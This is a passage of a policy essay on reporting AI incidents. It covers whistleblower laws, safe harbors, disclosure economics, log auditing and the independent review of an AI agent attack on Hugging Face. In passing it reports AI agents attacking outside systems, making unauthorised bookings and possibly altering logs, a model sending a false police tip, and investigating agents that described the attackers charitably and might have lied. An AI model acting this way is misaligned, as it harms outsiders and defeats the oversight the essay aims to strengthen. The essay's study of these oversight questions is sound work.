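In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company and risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After journalists reported on its exit agreements, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

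In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter calling for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were not yet illegal. Later that year, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, in which it described an anonymous hotline and told staff they may contact government agencies. In its scaling policy, revised the same autumn, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches and ruled out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

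Companies were slower to explain what happens to a report about an incident. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for published frameworks on reporting serious incidents and found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI introduced one in September 2026, after the German wiki became news.

SB 53 bars contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities or to the responsible people inside the company. It would not have settled Kokotajlo's dispute, because he wanted to warn the public, and SB 53 does not stop a company from paying an employee not to talk to journalists.

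### Europe, New York and Congress

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent danger. It covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It also covers relatives who might face retaliation over a report, which LawAI thinks California should have done too, because Bay Area couples often both work in AI. Companies with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months.

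Since August 2026 the directive has expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But it protects only people who report breaches of law, and some dangers break no law. If the Hugging Face attack was not a "serious incident" under the act, an OpenAI employee who told the AI Office about it would have needed to report some other breach to be protected. Uncertainty about what companies must report therefore leaves their staff unsure whether they are protected.

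New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The state's general whistleblower law partly makes up for this. LawAI explains that the law covers contractors and protects reports of a danger to public health or safety, even when only one person is at risk.

The FRONTIER Act would not protect employees who report incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists nine sections, none of them about whistleblowers, although the bill grew out of a longer draft that did protect them. An employee who told the Commerce Department about an incident could still lose her job, even though one cosponsor, Erin Houchin, said of the Hugging Face attack that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (quoted in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced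 AI* (2026)). The bill would also override state reporting rules. Even if California's ban on retaliation survived, employees could hardly report violations of rules that no longer applied.

Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a separate bill for AI employees in May 2025. It would protect those who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not anyone has broken the law. An employee who faced retaliation could get her job back, with back pay and damages, according to a Capitol Releases announcement. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended it to contractors. The engineer would not have to predict 50 deaths to be protected under this standard, but a report about eleven freight bookings might still involve too minor a danger to qualify.

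### Why better-led teams report more errors

These laws help most once an employee and a company are in conflict. When the engineer writes her report, she is more likely to be thinking about how her manager treated the last person who admitted a mistake.

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, studied drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units with better leaders and closer teamwork had more recorded errors, the opposite of what she expected. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, then observed the units and interviewed their staff. He found that nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in others hid them for fear of blame. The more open units generally had more recorded errors. Edmondson concluded in a 1996 paper that nurses in the better-led units were probably more willing to report mistakes, rather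 than making more of them.

Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody could count the errors that nurses had hidden. Later studies were larger. Edmondson's 1999 study covered 51 teams at a manufacturing company. People who felt safe admitting a problem to their teammates, a condition she called psychological safety, were more likely to ask for help and discuss errors.

Hannes Leroy and colleagues (2012) studied 54 nursing teams and found that teams with more psychological safety reported more treatment errors to their head nurse, while teams that gave safety a higher priority reported fewer, presumably because they made fewer. Both qualities were more common when head nurses followed the safety rules they promoted. These findings are correlations, so they can't prove that changing the manager would change what people report.

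The number of reports can't show whether safety is improving at an AI company, as in aviation. If a board sets a target of fewer reports, it will probably get fewer, because managers can meet the target by discouraging staff from reporting.

### When lawyers run the investigation

A company that expects a lawsuit often has its lawyers direct the investigation. In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold what employees tell its lawyers so that the lawyers can advise it. A related rule protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that the privilege can cover interviews with ordinary employees but not the underlying facts, so the cargo's owner could still obtain the engineer's logs and question her under oath about Wednesday.

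This privilege belongs to the company, which can later hand over an engineer's interview without her consent to satisfy a prosecutor. Company lawyers normally begin an interview by telling the employee that they do not represent her. An Air Force mechanic who speaks to a safety board, by contrast, gets a promise that nobody will use his words against him.

Experience with data breaches suggests that involving lawyers also leads investigators to write less down. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations in writing, and sometimes not to write a report at all. The lawyers also limited who in the company could see the findings, so the people responsible for security could miss the lessons.

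Courts have given lawyers reason to be this cautious. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to release an investigator's report to customers who were suing over a data breach. The bank had commissioned the report through its outside lawyers, but the judge found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Capital One had also given copies to about fifty employees, four regulators and its accountant. Lawyers who read that ruling are likely to advise clients to share such reports with fewer people.

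According to Hoefer, the federal guidance of October 2026 asks AI companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes and prepare reports after an incident. A cautious lawyer would advise against creating these records. Since the guidance is voluntary and gives these records no legal protection, a company has good reason to take that advice.

A company could reduce the conflict by separating the factual record from the legal analysis. Engineers could write the record and the list of repairs as part of their normal job, and the company would accept that a court might order the release of both documents. Lawyers could confidentially analyze who might owe damages to whom. The company would lose some secrecy, but its engineers and other companies could read and use the lessons. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to exchange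 information about vulnerabilities and threats, so one could warn the others about a fault in a testing system without sending them the whole incident report.

### From confidentiality to immunity

Governments can offer companies much more protection than they do now. The table lists the options roughly from weakest to strongest, and each requires someone to give something up.

| Protection | What the company gains | What others lose |
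|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records requests | Journalists and competitors can't get the report from the agency | The public can't read the report |
| No waiver of legal privilege | It can show an agency its lawyers' analysis and still withhold it from others | Plaintiffs lose one argument for obtaining the analysis |
| Inadmissibility in lawsuits | Nobody can use the report as evidence in a civil case | Injured parties must prove their case from logs and testimony |
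| No penalty based on the report | A regulator needs other evidence to punish it | The regulator loses its easiest evidence |
| Reduced penalty | It pays less even if the regulator proves a violation | The public loses some deterrence |
| Full immunity | It pays no penalty and perhaps no damages | The public loses the deterrent, and injured parties may lose compensation |

California and New York offer only the exemption from public-records requests. The FRONTIER Act would add little. According to PRIA's summary of the bill, *FRONTIER Act*, it would create a confidential channel for incident reports and exempt independent assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act.

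Outsiders lose very little if companies keep legal privilege over documents they give to an agency. Normally, a company that shares a privileged document with an agency loses the right to withhold it from everyone else. Without a rule to prevent this, the company would not send its analysis, and plaintiffs still would not see it.

Making a report inadmissible protects the company less than it seems to, unless the law also stops plaintiffs from obtaining the report before trial. If the cargo's owner read the engineer's account, the owner would know to ask about the ignored alert and the postponed work, and could then prove both from other documents.

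A rule against penalties based on the report needs limits. The FAA makes pilots this promise but can still learn of violations from radar, while an AI regulator usually has no independent source. Australian officials learned of the Medicare breach only from OpenAI's email, so if they had promised not to use anything they learned through it, they might never have been able to penalize the company. A narrower rule could protect the company's explanation of why the breach happened while leaving the logs open to regulators.

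Congress already accepted a bargain of this kind in a 2022 law that required companies to report cyberattacks against critical infrastructure and largely combined the protections in the first four rows of the table. Legislators may be less generous to a company whose own agent did the damage than to the victim of someone else's attack.

Full immunity is the hardest protection to defend because it would deny compensation to people harmed by the incident. An agency can waive its own fine, but the shipping firm and the cargo's owner never agreed to take part in a safety experiment. A safe harbor could remove the fine and still leave the company liable for the delayed cargo.

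Some conduct should cost a company its protection entirely:

- knowingly giving false information or leaving out important facts;
- deleting or altering logs;
- punishing an employee for raising the problem;
- failing to warn the people affected;
- continuing a test after learning that it was seriously endangering others.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, goes further and suggests legal sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. That could discourage early reports, which often turn out to be wrong. For example, OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack missed the agents' main motive, and a lawyer who feared a charge of negligence would have advised the company to wait. It would be safer to require prompt corrections and reserve the sanctions for companies that don't make them.

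### One company's decision in numbers

Suppose the engineer's managers estimate that reporting the freight bookings would cost the company 10 units in legal fees, penalties and lost business. Hiding them would cost 40 if someone found out, and the managers put the chance of that at 20 percent. Hiding the incident therefore costs 8 on average (0.20 × 40), less than the 10 for reporting it, so a company that cares only about money stays silent.

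| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 0.20 × 40 = 8 | Hide |
| A safe harbor lowers the cost of reporting | 6 | 0.20 × 40 = 8 | Report |
| Discovery becomes more likely | 10 | 0.30 × 40 = 12 | Report |
| Getting caught becomes more expensive | 10 | 0.20 × 55 = 11 | Report |

Each of these changes is enough to make the company report, but they have different effects on its incentive to prevent incidents. Before any change, the company would hide an incident and expect it to cost 8. The safe harbor lowers that expected cost to 6, so the company has slightly less reason to spend money on safer tests. The company has more reason to spend if discovery becomes more likely, because the expected cost rises to 10.

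In a 1994 paper on self-reporting, the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that the government can charge those who confess about as much as those who stay silent would pay on average. In this example, the reduced penalty for reporting should be just under 8. The company would then report, and would still have almost as much reason to prevent incidents. Full immunity may weaken that incentive too much.

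Protecting employees who report makes a hidden incident more likely to be discovered. The company is indifferent between reporting and hiding an incident when the chance of discovery is 25 percent. At that point, it would report if managers believed that one more person might safely go to the attorney general. An employee can therefore influence the company's decision without ever contacting anyone.

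Legislators can also increase the penalty for hiding an incident. California caps its fine for failing to report at $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day. If each day without a report counted, a company that hid an incident for 100 days could owe $100 million. For voluntary systems, IAPS suggests that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The last row of the table shows the result if a company caught hiding an incident loses a deposit of 15.

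The example also shows that a safe harbor would fail when outsiders are unlikely to discover an incident. Many tests run entirely on a company's own computers, where the chance of outside discovery might be only 2 percent. The average loss from hiding an incident would then be 0.8, and no plausible safe harbor could bring the loss from reporting below that. For these incidents, regulators would need auditors who can read the logs, or employees willing to speak.

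A company can also avoid the decision by never searching its logs, so a safe harbor should require companies to keep logs and search them.

No legislature can remove all the drawbacks of reporting, because a legal safe harbor doesn't prevent criticism. According to Hoefer, Anthropic discovered in late September 2026 that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. It told the police in early October, and they criticized the delay of roughly two months.

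### Is an AI company like a pilot?

Much of the experience with protecting people who report incidents involves individuals such as pilots. Critics of safe harbors can reasonably ask why an AI company should get the same leniency. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude has usually made a mistake, gains nothing from it, and could die because of it, whereas an AI company chose to build its agent, hopes to profit from it, and puts much of the risk on other people.

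The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that, under a proposed system of mandatory government testing, liability for severe harm would give developers a reason to meet their other obligations, with no blanket safe harbor. This is a good argument against full immunity, but a much weaker one against keeping a company's explanation out of court, because injured parties could still use the logs to prove their case and win damages.

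Governments also show leniency to companies that broke the law on purpose. The first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess to the US Justice Department can avoid criminal charges if it meets certain conditions, including trying to compensate its victims. The policy works largely because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI company that has an incident on its own computers has no fellow conspirator who might report it, but its employees could. A safe harbor for companies would therefore work better alongside stronger protection for staff who report.

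The people who know what went wrong are individuals, as fallible as any pilot, but protecting their company does not automatically protect them. The engineer's company could report the bookings, accept a reduced penalty and fire her for ignoring the alert. A law could prevent this by making just culture a condition of the safe harbor.

The closest evidence about organizations comes from the hospital studies, which support modest protection. Hospitals that told patients the truth did not generally face higher liability costs, but they also offered to pay when their care had been unreasonable. Nothing in those studies suggests that an organization needs immunity from its victims' claims to be honest with them.

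Nobody knows how AI companies would respond to a safe harbor, which is the best argument for GovAI's recommendation to pilot one before making it permanent. A cautious trial might last three years and cover only near misses and incidents that caused no serious injuries. It would keep companies' explanations out of lawsuits and penalty proceedings, but would not protect their logs or limit anyone's right to compensation.

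To judge the trial, officials would need more than a count of reports. They could have auditors search a random sample of each company's test logs for incidents and check how many the company had reported. Federal inspectors did much the same with patients' records. If only volunteers took part, the results might mainly describe companies that were already candid, so the auditors should also sample logs at companies outside the trial.

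The protection would have to outlast the trial, because the cargo's owner might not sue until a year after it ended. The engineer would need to know, before she wrote about what happened on Wednesday, that he still couldn't obtain her account then.

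## How can outsiders trust a record they cannot read in full?

If a law keeps the engineer's account from the cargo's owner, then the owner, regulators and journalists have to judge the company by whatever else they can see. After a plane crash, they can see a great deal. UPS Flight 2976 crashed shortly after takeoff from Louisville on November 4, 2025. The crash had killed three crew members and twelve people on the ground by the end of the year, according to AeroXplorer's *AI Has Found a New Way Into Aviation Crash Investigations*. The NTSB keeps cockpit audio private, but people can know that a plane crashed, and where and when, without hearing it.

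The only evidence of an AI incident may be in the developer's logs. The freight bookings left a trace at the shipping firm, but if the agent had crossed a limit inside a sealed test, only the developer would know. Outsiders therefore have to ask first whether an incident happened, and then whether the published account is complete.

### When silence looks like guilt

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, explained why customers can treat a company's silence as evidence of a bad record. In a simple example, eleven AI companies had between zero and ten incidents last year, each a different number, and each can prove its number. The company with zero publishes at once. Customers then know that every silent company had at least one incident, and they assume each had something like the average for the group. That makes the company with one incident look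 worse than it is, so it publishes too. The same reasoning applies to the company with two, then three, until only the company with ten has nothing to gain by publishing, and customers can correctly infer from its silence that its record is the worst.

This depends on some strong assumptions. Everyone must know that the company has the information, false statements must be easy to expose, and publishing must cost little. In 1985 another economist, Ronald Dye, dropped the first assumption. If outsiders think a company may not know its own number, a company with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one that has found nothing. Its silence is still somewhat suspicious, but no longer proves that it is hiding bad news.

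AI companies fit Dye's version better. Google did not learn of Gemini's intrusions until about two months after they happened, and it then chose to stay silent for another seven weeks. Nothing visible from outside changed when it found out. *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an essay on government influence over AI models, describes a similar problem with Anthropic's filters on biology questions. The government may have made no demands about them, been satisfied with the existing filters, or made private demands that the filters already met. The essay calls these histories "observationally identical".

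How suspicious an outsider should be of a company's silence depends on how likely companies are to disclose incidents. If 300 of 1,000 companies had a serious incident last year, and each incident had a 50 percent chance of disclosure, 150 companies would disclose and 150 would stay silent. The 700 companies with nothing to disclose would be silent too, so 150 of the 850 silent companies, or about 18 percent, would have an undisclosed incident. If the chance of disclosure were 90 percent, it would be 30 of 730, or about 4 percent.

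In general, if p is the chance that a company had an incident and d is the chance that it would disclose one, the chance of a hidden incident after silence is:

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Chance that the company would disclose an incident (d) | Suspicion after silence if p is 30 percent | Suspicion after silence if p is 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 30 percent | 80 percent |
| 50 percent | 18 percent | 67 percent |
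| 90 percent | 4 percent | 29 percent |
| 99 percent | 0.4 percent | 4 percent |

The top row shows a company that never discloses anything, so its silence gives outsiders no new information. The right-hand column shows a company that people already expect to have incidents. It has to disclose 99 percent of them before its silence is as reassuring as the other company's at 90 percent. A company that has just had several incidents is in roughly this position, and good behavior may earn it little trust at first.

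Both the company's honesty and its ability to find incidents affect d. If it disclosed every incident it found but found only 60 percent of them, d would be 60 percent. At a p of 30 percent, an outsider who saw no disclosure should then put the chance of an undisclosed incident at about 15 percent. The outsider would be right to worry even though nobody at the company was hiding anything. Nobody knows p or d for any AI company, so reasonable people can disagree about what its silence means. Remedies that let outsiders estimate d would help them as much as remedies that raise it.

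### Why more reports can be good news

Totals of reported incidents are a poor guide to safety in AI, as they are in aviation, but people will compare them once companies report. Suppose an AI company has 100 incidents in one year and its staff report 14 of them, the same share that American hospitals captured in the first federal study. The next year, the company makes its tests safer and persuades staff that nobody will punish them for reporting. Incidents fall to 70, but staff report 28 of them, twice as many as the year before.

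The company had 30 percent fewer incidents, but the share that staff reported rose from 14 to 40 percent, so the number of reports doubled. Anyone who sees only that number will conclude that the company's safety record is twice as bad as before.

A company can reduce the confusion by publishing figures that don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. For example, software could count each time an agent contacted a computer outside its permitted list, and the company could publish that count beside the number of tests it ran. This is like counting close encounters from radar tracks. The count would still rise if the company improved its monitoring, so the company would have to say when it changed the software.

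### Estimating what nobody reported

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net a second batch and see what share of it is marked.

Suppose a developer reports 40 incidents for the year, and outside researchers working from public traces find 25. Ten incidents are on both lists, so the developer reported 40 percent of the incidents the researchers found. If it also reported 40 percent of the incidents they missed, there were about 100 incidents in total (40 × 25 ÷ 10). The two lists together contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 are on neither list.

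The estimate relies on several assumptions:

- Both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident.
- Whoever compares the lists can tell when two entries describe the same event.
- An incident's appearance on one list does not affect its chance of appearing on the other.
- On at least one of the lists, every incident had about the same chance of appearing.

De-identification makes the second assumption hard to meet. If the person comparing the lists recognized only five of the ten matches, the estimate would double to 200.

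The third assumption already looks doubtful, because in all four of the best-documented cases from 2026, someone else told the public before the company did. If the developer listed five of the ten shared incidents only because outsiders had exposed them, it would have reported 35 on its own. Five of those would match the other list, so the estimate would be 175 (35 × 25 ÷ 5).

Incidents in sealed tests are a problem for the last assumption because outside researchers cannot find them. The estimate would still be right if the developer reported those incidents as readily as public ones. But the developer has less reason to report events that nobody else can discover, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. An outsider can use the method to show that a developer's list is far from complete, but it would be unwise to treat the estimate as a count.

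An industry can record nearly all of its incidents if it draws on enough sources. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study by Dolbeer, which estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic employees supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent that others had submitted. A pilot, a mechanic and an airport worker can each discover the same bird strike, since it may leave a carcass on the runway and a dent in the wing, but an AI developer's staff may be the only people who discover an incident there.

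### Six days at OpenAI

An outsider who can't read a record may still trust someone who has read it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let three researchers examine the attack on Hugging Face: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report describes the terms of their access in unusual detail, so it is a good test of how independent such a review can be.

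Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days in its offices. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models on the evidence. They could ask for data but could not search the company's systems themselves.

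The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. OpenAI also set the period covered. Fortune (2026) and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood, gave it as July 7 to 13. The full report gives a start date of June 26, though nearly all the evidence the researchers read dated from July 7 or later.

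In July, before the work at OpenAI began, METR published its view of what a proper investigation requires. The table compares that standard, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with what the researchers got.

| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | They could run one model, but not the one behind about 95 percent of the agents |
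| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| The ability to search training data | How the behavior arose in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI is easier to defend as that kind of investigation.

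OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the researchers could open with a statement about the redactions, which says that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can't check this, but the three named researchers risk their reputations if it is false. They also disclosed some of the limits they worked under. For example, their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but the company let them publish only thirty verbatim.

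Unlike NTSB investigators, who don't need an airline's invitation, METR depends on good relationships with AI companies. Its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They wrote in a footnote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive claims, but readers can't tell which judgment calls were affected or how the report would have read if METR hadn't needed future invitations.

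Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which someone had destroyed the wreckage and investigators had only days to examine what was left. The comparison is fair for the events before the attack. On July 6, while repairing an earlier security problem, OpenAI replaced the system the agents used to exchange messages, which erased the messages in it. The researchers saw only one transcript from before that date, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps.

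It is less fair for the week of the attack. The researchers had tens of thousands of the agents' messages from that week and used them to check whether their transcripts were complete. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. This check resembles the comparison of two lists, but its weakness is that both lists came from OpenAI.

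Cotra later defended the report on different grounds, arguing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that an evaluator should publish as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views and judge the evaluator's competence. She thought a careful reader of the Hugging Face report could interpret it about as well as she could, though the team had not shared its code or the instructions it gave its AI tools. She has an obvious interest in the report's reputation, but her argument is sound, because readers who see detailed evidence rely less on the investigators' judgment, though they must still trust the investigators' honesty.

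Those AI tools are a further reason for caution. The three researchers had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned that relying on these agents could have weakened the investigation. The agents made errors that the researchers did not catch for some time, and tended to describe the attackers' conduct too charitably. The researchers did not notice the agents lying but could not rule it out.

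On balance, the report is good evidence of what the agents did during one week in July. It includes almost nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand and how they responded, which was where people most suspected a cover-up. The public learned about the early warnings from OpenAI's own report, which the researchers did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

METR saw far more at Anthropic that autumn, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

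### Keeping the evidence and checking it

OpenAI had good reason to replace the compromised system on July 6, but it could have copied the contents first. A rule on preserving evidence would require a company that suspects an incident to immediately copy the logs, the messages and the affected model to storage that the people involved can't alter. Investigators may want to run the model again under similar conditions. OpenAI kept the main model from the attack in encrypted form, but told the researchers that even its own staff could not use it. The company may have had sound security reasons, but preserved evidence is of little use to investigators if they can't examine it.

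Outsiders also need a way to tell whether someone changed the logs later. A company can run each day's logs through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and give that string to an outside body. If anyone alters even one entry, the same calculation will produce a different string. The outside body learns nothing about what is in the logs. A matching string proves that nobody has edited the file since the deposit, but not that the file was complete to begin with. In the Hugging Face case, agents may have been able to alter some of the records before OpenAI copied them on July 20. The researchers thought it unlikely that the agents had done so, but a daily deposit would have left much less doubt.

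Auditors could then choose test runs at random and search them for incidents the company had not reported. If one run in every 100 contained such an incident, a random sample of 300 runs would include at least one such run about 95 percent of the time. The sampling would give outsiders an estimate of d that doesn't come from the company, which they lack when a company is silent. It would also supply a second list that includes sealed tests.

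Random samples often miss rare events. If only one run in 10,000 contained an unreported incident, the same sample would have a 97 percent chance of missing them all. Auditors should therefore also examine every run in which a monitoring tool raised a serious alert, and report those results separately. Auditors also have to choose the runs themselves. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts it gave the METR and Redwood researchers by searching for signs of the intrusion. That is a sensible way to study an intrusion, but it can't show what else the agents were doing. Because auditors will need AI to read so much text, they should use models from more than one developer, so that no model is the only one reviewing its own runs.

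An independent custodian with a legal right to the records would avoid the problem described in the footnote, which affects auditors who work by invitation. The custodian could hold the sealed file, give auditors access to it, and answer narrow questions from people who can't read it, such as whether it contains any warning from before the incident.

No such body exists for AI, and even a legislature can have no way to get withheld material checked. In November 2026 the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's assessment. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), the company refused to give the committee the omitted material because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that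 this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The company may well be right that publishing the material would be dangerous, but that is a weaker reason for keeping it from a custodian, who could read it privately, as American judges read disputed accident and hospital reports.

A custodian can also hold originals that would be risky to publish even in altered form. The NTSB's public file on the UPS crash included spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and people used AI to turn them back into approximate cockpit audio. In NPR's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private*, one man said this took him about ten minutes. The NTSB temporarily took down its public files on every crash while it reviewed them. An AI developer that publishes logs with the names removed could have the same problem, since a reader with a capable model might work out who wrote what.

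### Fixed dates and false statements

The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report within 30 days of a major accident, even if the early findings embarrass someone. The agency does not choose the timing, so people read little into it. OpenAI decided when to release each of its statements about Hugging Face, so people had reason to ask why each addition came out when it did.

A fixed timetable would work even better if companies had to file a statement every quarter, even when they had found nothing, because outsiders would no longer have to guess what a company's silence means. But a bare "no incidents" would bring back Dye's problem, because a company that never searched its logs could honestly report that. The statement would have to say how many tests the company ran, how many of them it searched, and how it searched them. For each incident, it should also say when the incident happened,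 when staff discovered it, and when they told those affected, so that readers can tell late detection from concealment.

Penalties should spare honest early mistakes and apply to statements a company knew were false and errors it found but left uncorrected. Grossman and Milgrom's argument depends on some such penalty, because customers learn nothing from a company's silence or its statements if it can lie without penalty. California and New York already forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but most of the incidents of 2026 fell well below that level. Penalties also depend on audits to expose false statements.

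### Reviewers who may say what was withheld

Some material will stay secret under any of these arrangements, but a reviewer who has read it can at least describe what is missing. METR's assessment of Anthropic included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR (2026) also considered whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for its redactions in a review of a different Anthropic report earlier that year. Describing what is missing is more useful than a bare assurance because readers can see which conclusions rest on hidden evidence and give them less weight.

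A reviewer's judgment is still a poor substitute for the evidence. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) observed that METR controlled its conclusions but Anthropic controlled the evidence, and quoted METR's admission that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". METR could still disagree with the company despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold.

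The terms of outside review have been changing quickly, mostly in the reviewers' favor. Anthropic could redact any passage of a review that METR published on October 20, or veto its publication, but did neither, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). By then Anthropic had announced better terms for future work. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access much like an employee's. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic also gave up its veto and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and legally privileged material. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. The new redaction limits did not yet apply to the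 assessment METR published in November, and Anthropic could still redact any non-public information from it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, listed its terms in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI declines to do so. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued they fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

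Apollo's rule about conversations would suit the engineer's case fairly well. A reviewer could publish the times of the eleven bookings from the logs and add that a confidential statement described an earlier warning, which the company had declined to confirm. The cargo's owner still couldn't read what the engineer wrote about Wednesday, but he and his lawyer would know there had been a warning and what to ask her under oath.

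## How do the proposed designs for AI incident reporting compare?

Apollo's terms bind only OpenAI, so another developer could offer its reviewers much less. Several groups have proposed permanent systems that would put many companies under the same rules. The proposals differ mainly in who receives a report and what the recipient may do with it.

### Seven choices

Wei and Heim describe a reporting system by seven choices its designers make. The first three are whether the system is for learning or accountability, who sends and receives the reports, and whether it covers safety incidents (an AI system harms someone), security incidents (someone attacks an AI system) or violations of rights. The fourth is how far a danger must develop before anyone reports it. In the engineer's case, the test machine's connection to the real website was a hazard, and starting the agent on that machine created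 what Wei and Heim call a "situation", which can lead to a near miss or actual harm. The last three choices are whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's name, and what the recipient does with a report, from sharing a lesson to imposing a fine.

The table applies these choices to four designs. The two-track system combines a confidential custodian like NASA with a public investigator like the NTSB.

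| Choice | Industry exchange (SAFE) | Government hub | Regulator | Two tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning | Learning | Accountability | Learning from the custodian, a public account from the board |
| Who reports to whom | Member organizations to the exchange | Companies, staff and researchers to an agency that can't punish them | Developers to an agency that can | Staff to the custodian, companies to the board |
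| Type of incident | Cyber incidents involving AI agents | Safety and security | Whatever the law defines | Safety and security |
| Stage of danger | Harm and certain near misses | Hazards, near misses and harm | Mostly severe harm | Any stage for the custodian, serious incidents for the board |
| Compulsory? | Only for organizations that join | No | Yes | For companies but not for staff |
| Reporter's name | Confidential | Confidential or anonymous | Known to the regulator | Confidential for staff, public for companies |
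| What follows | Shared guidance and some public reports | Warnings and shared lessons | Inspections and penalties | Warnings from the custodian, a published investigation by the board |

None of these designs does much for violations of rights, such as a hiring model that discriminates.

### SAFE, an exchange run by industry

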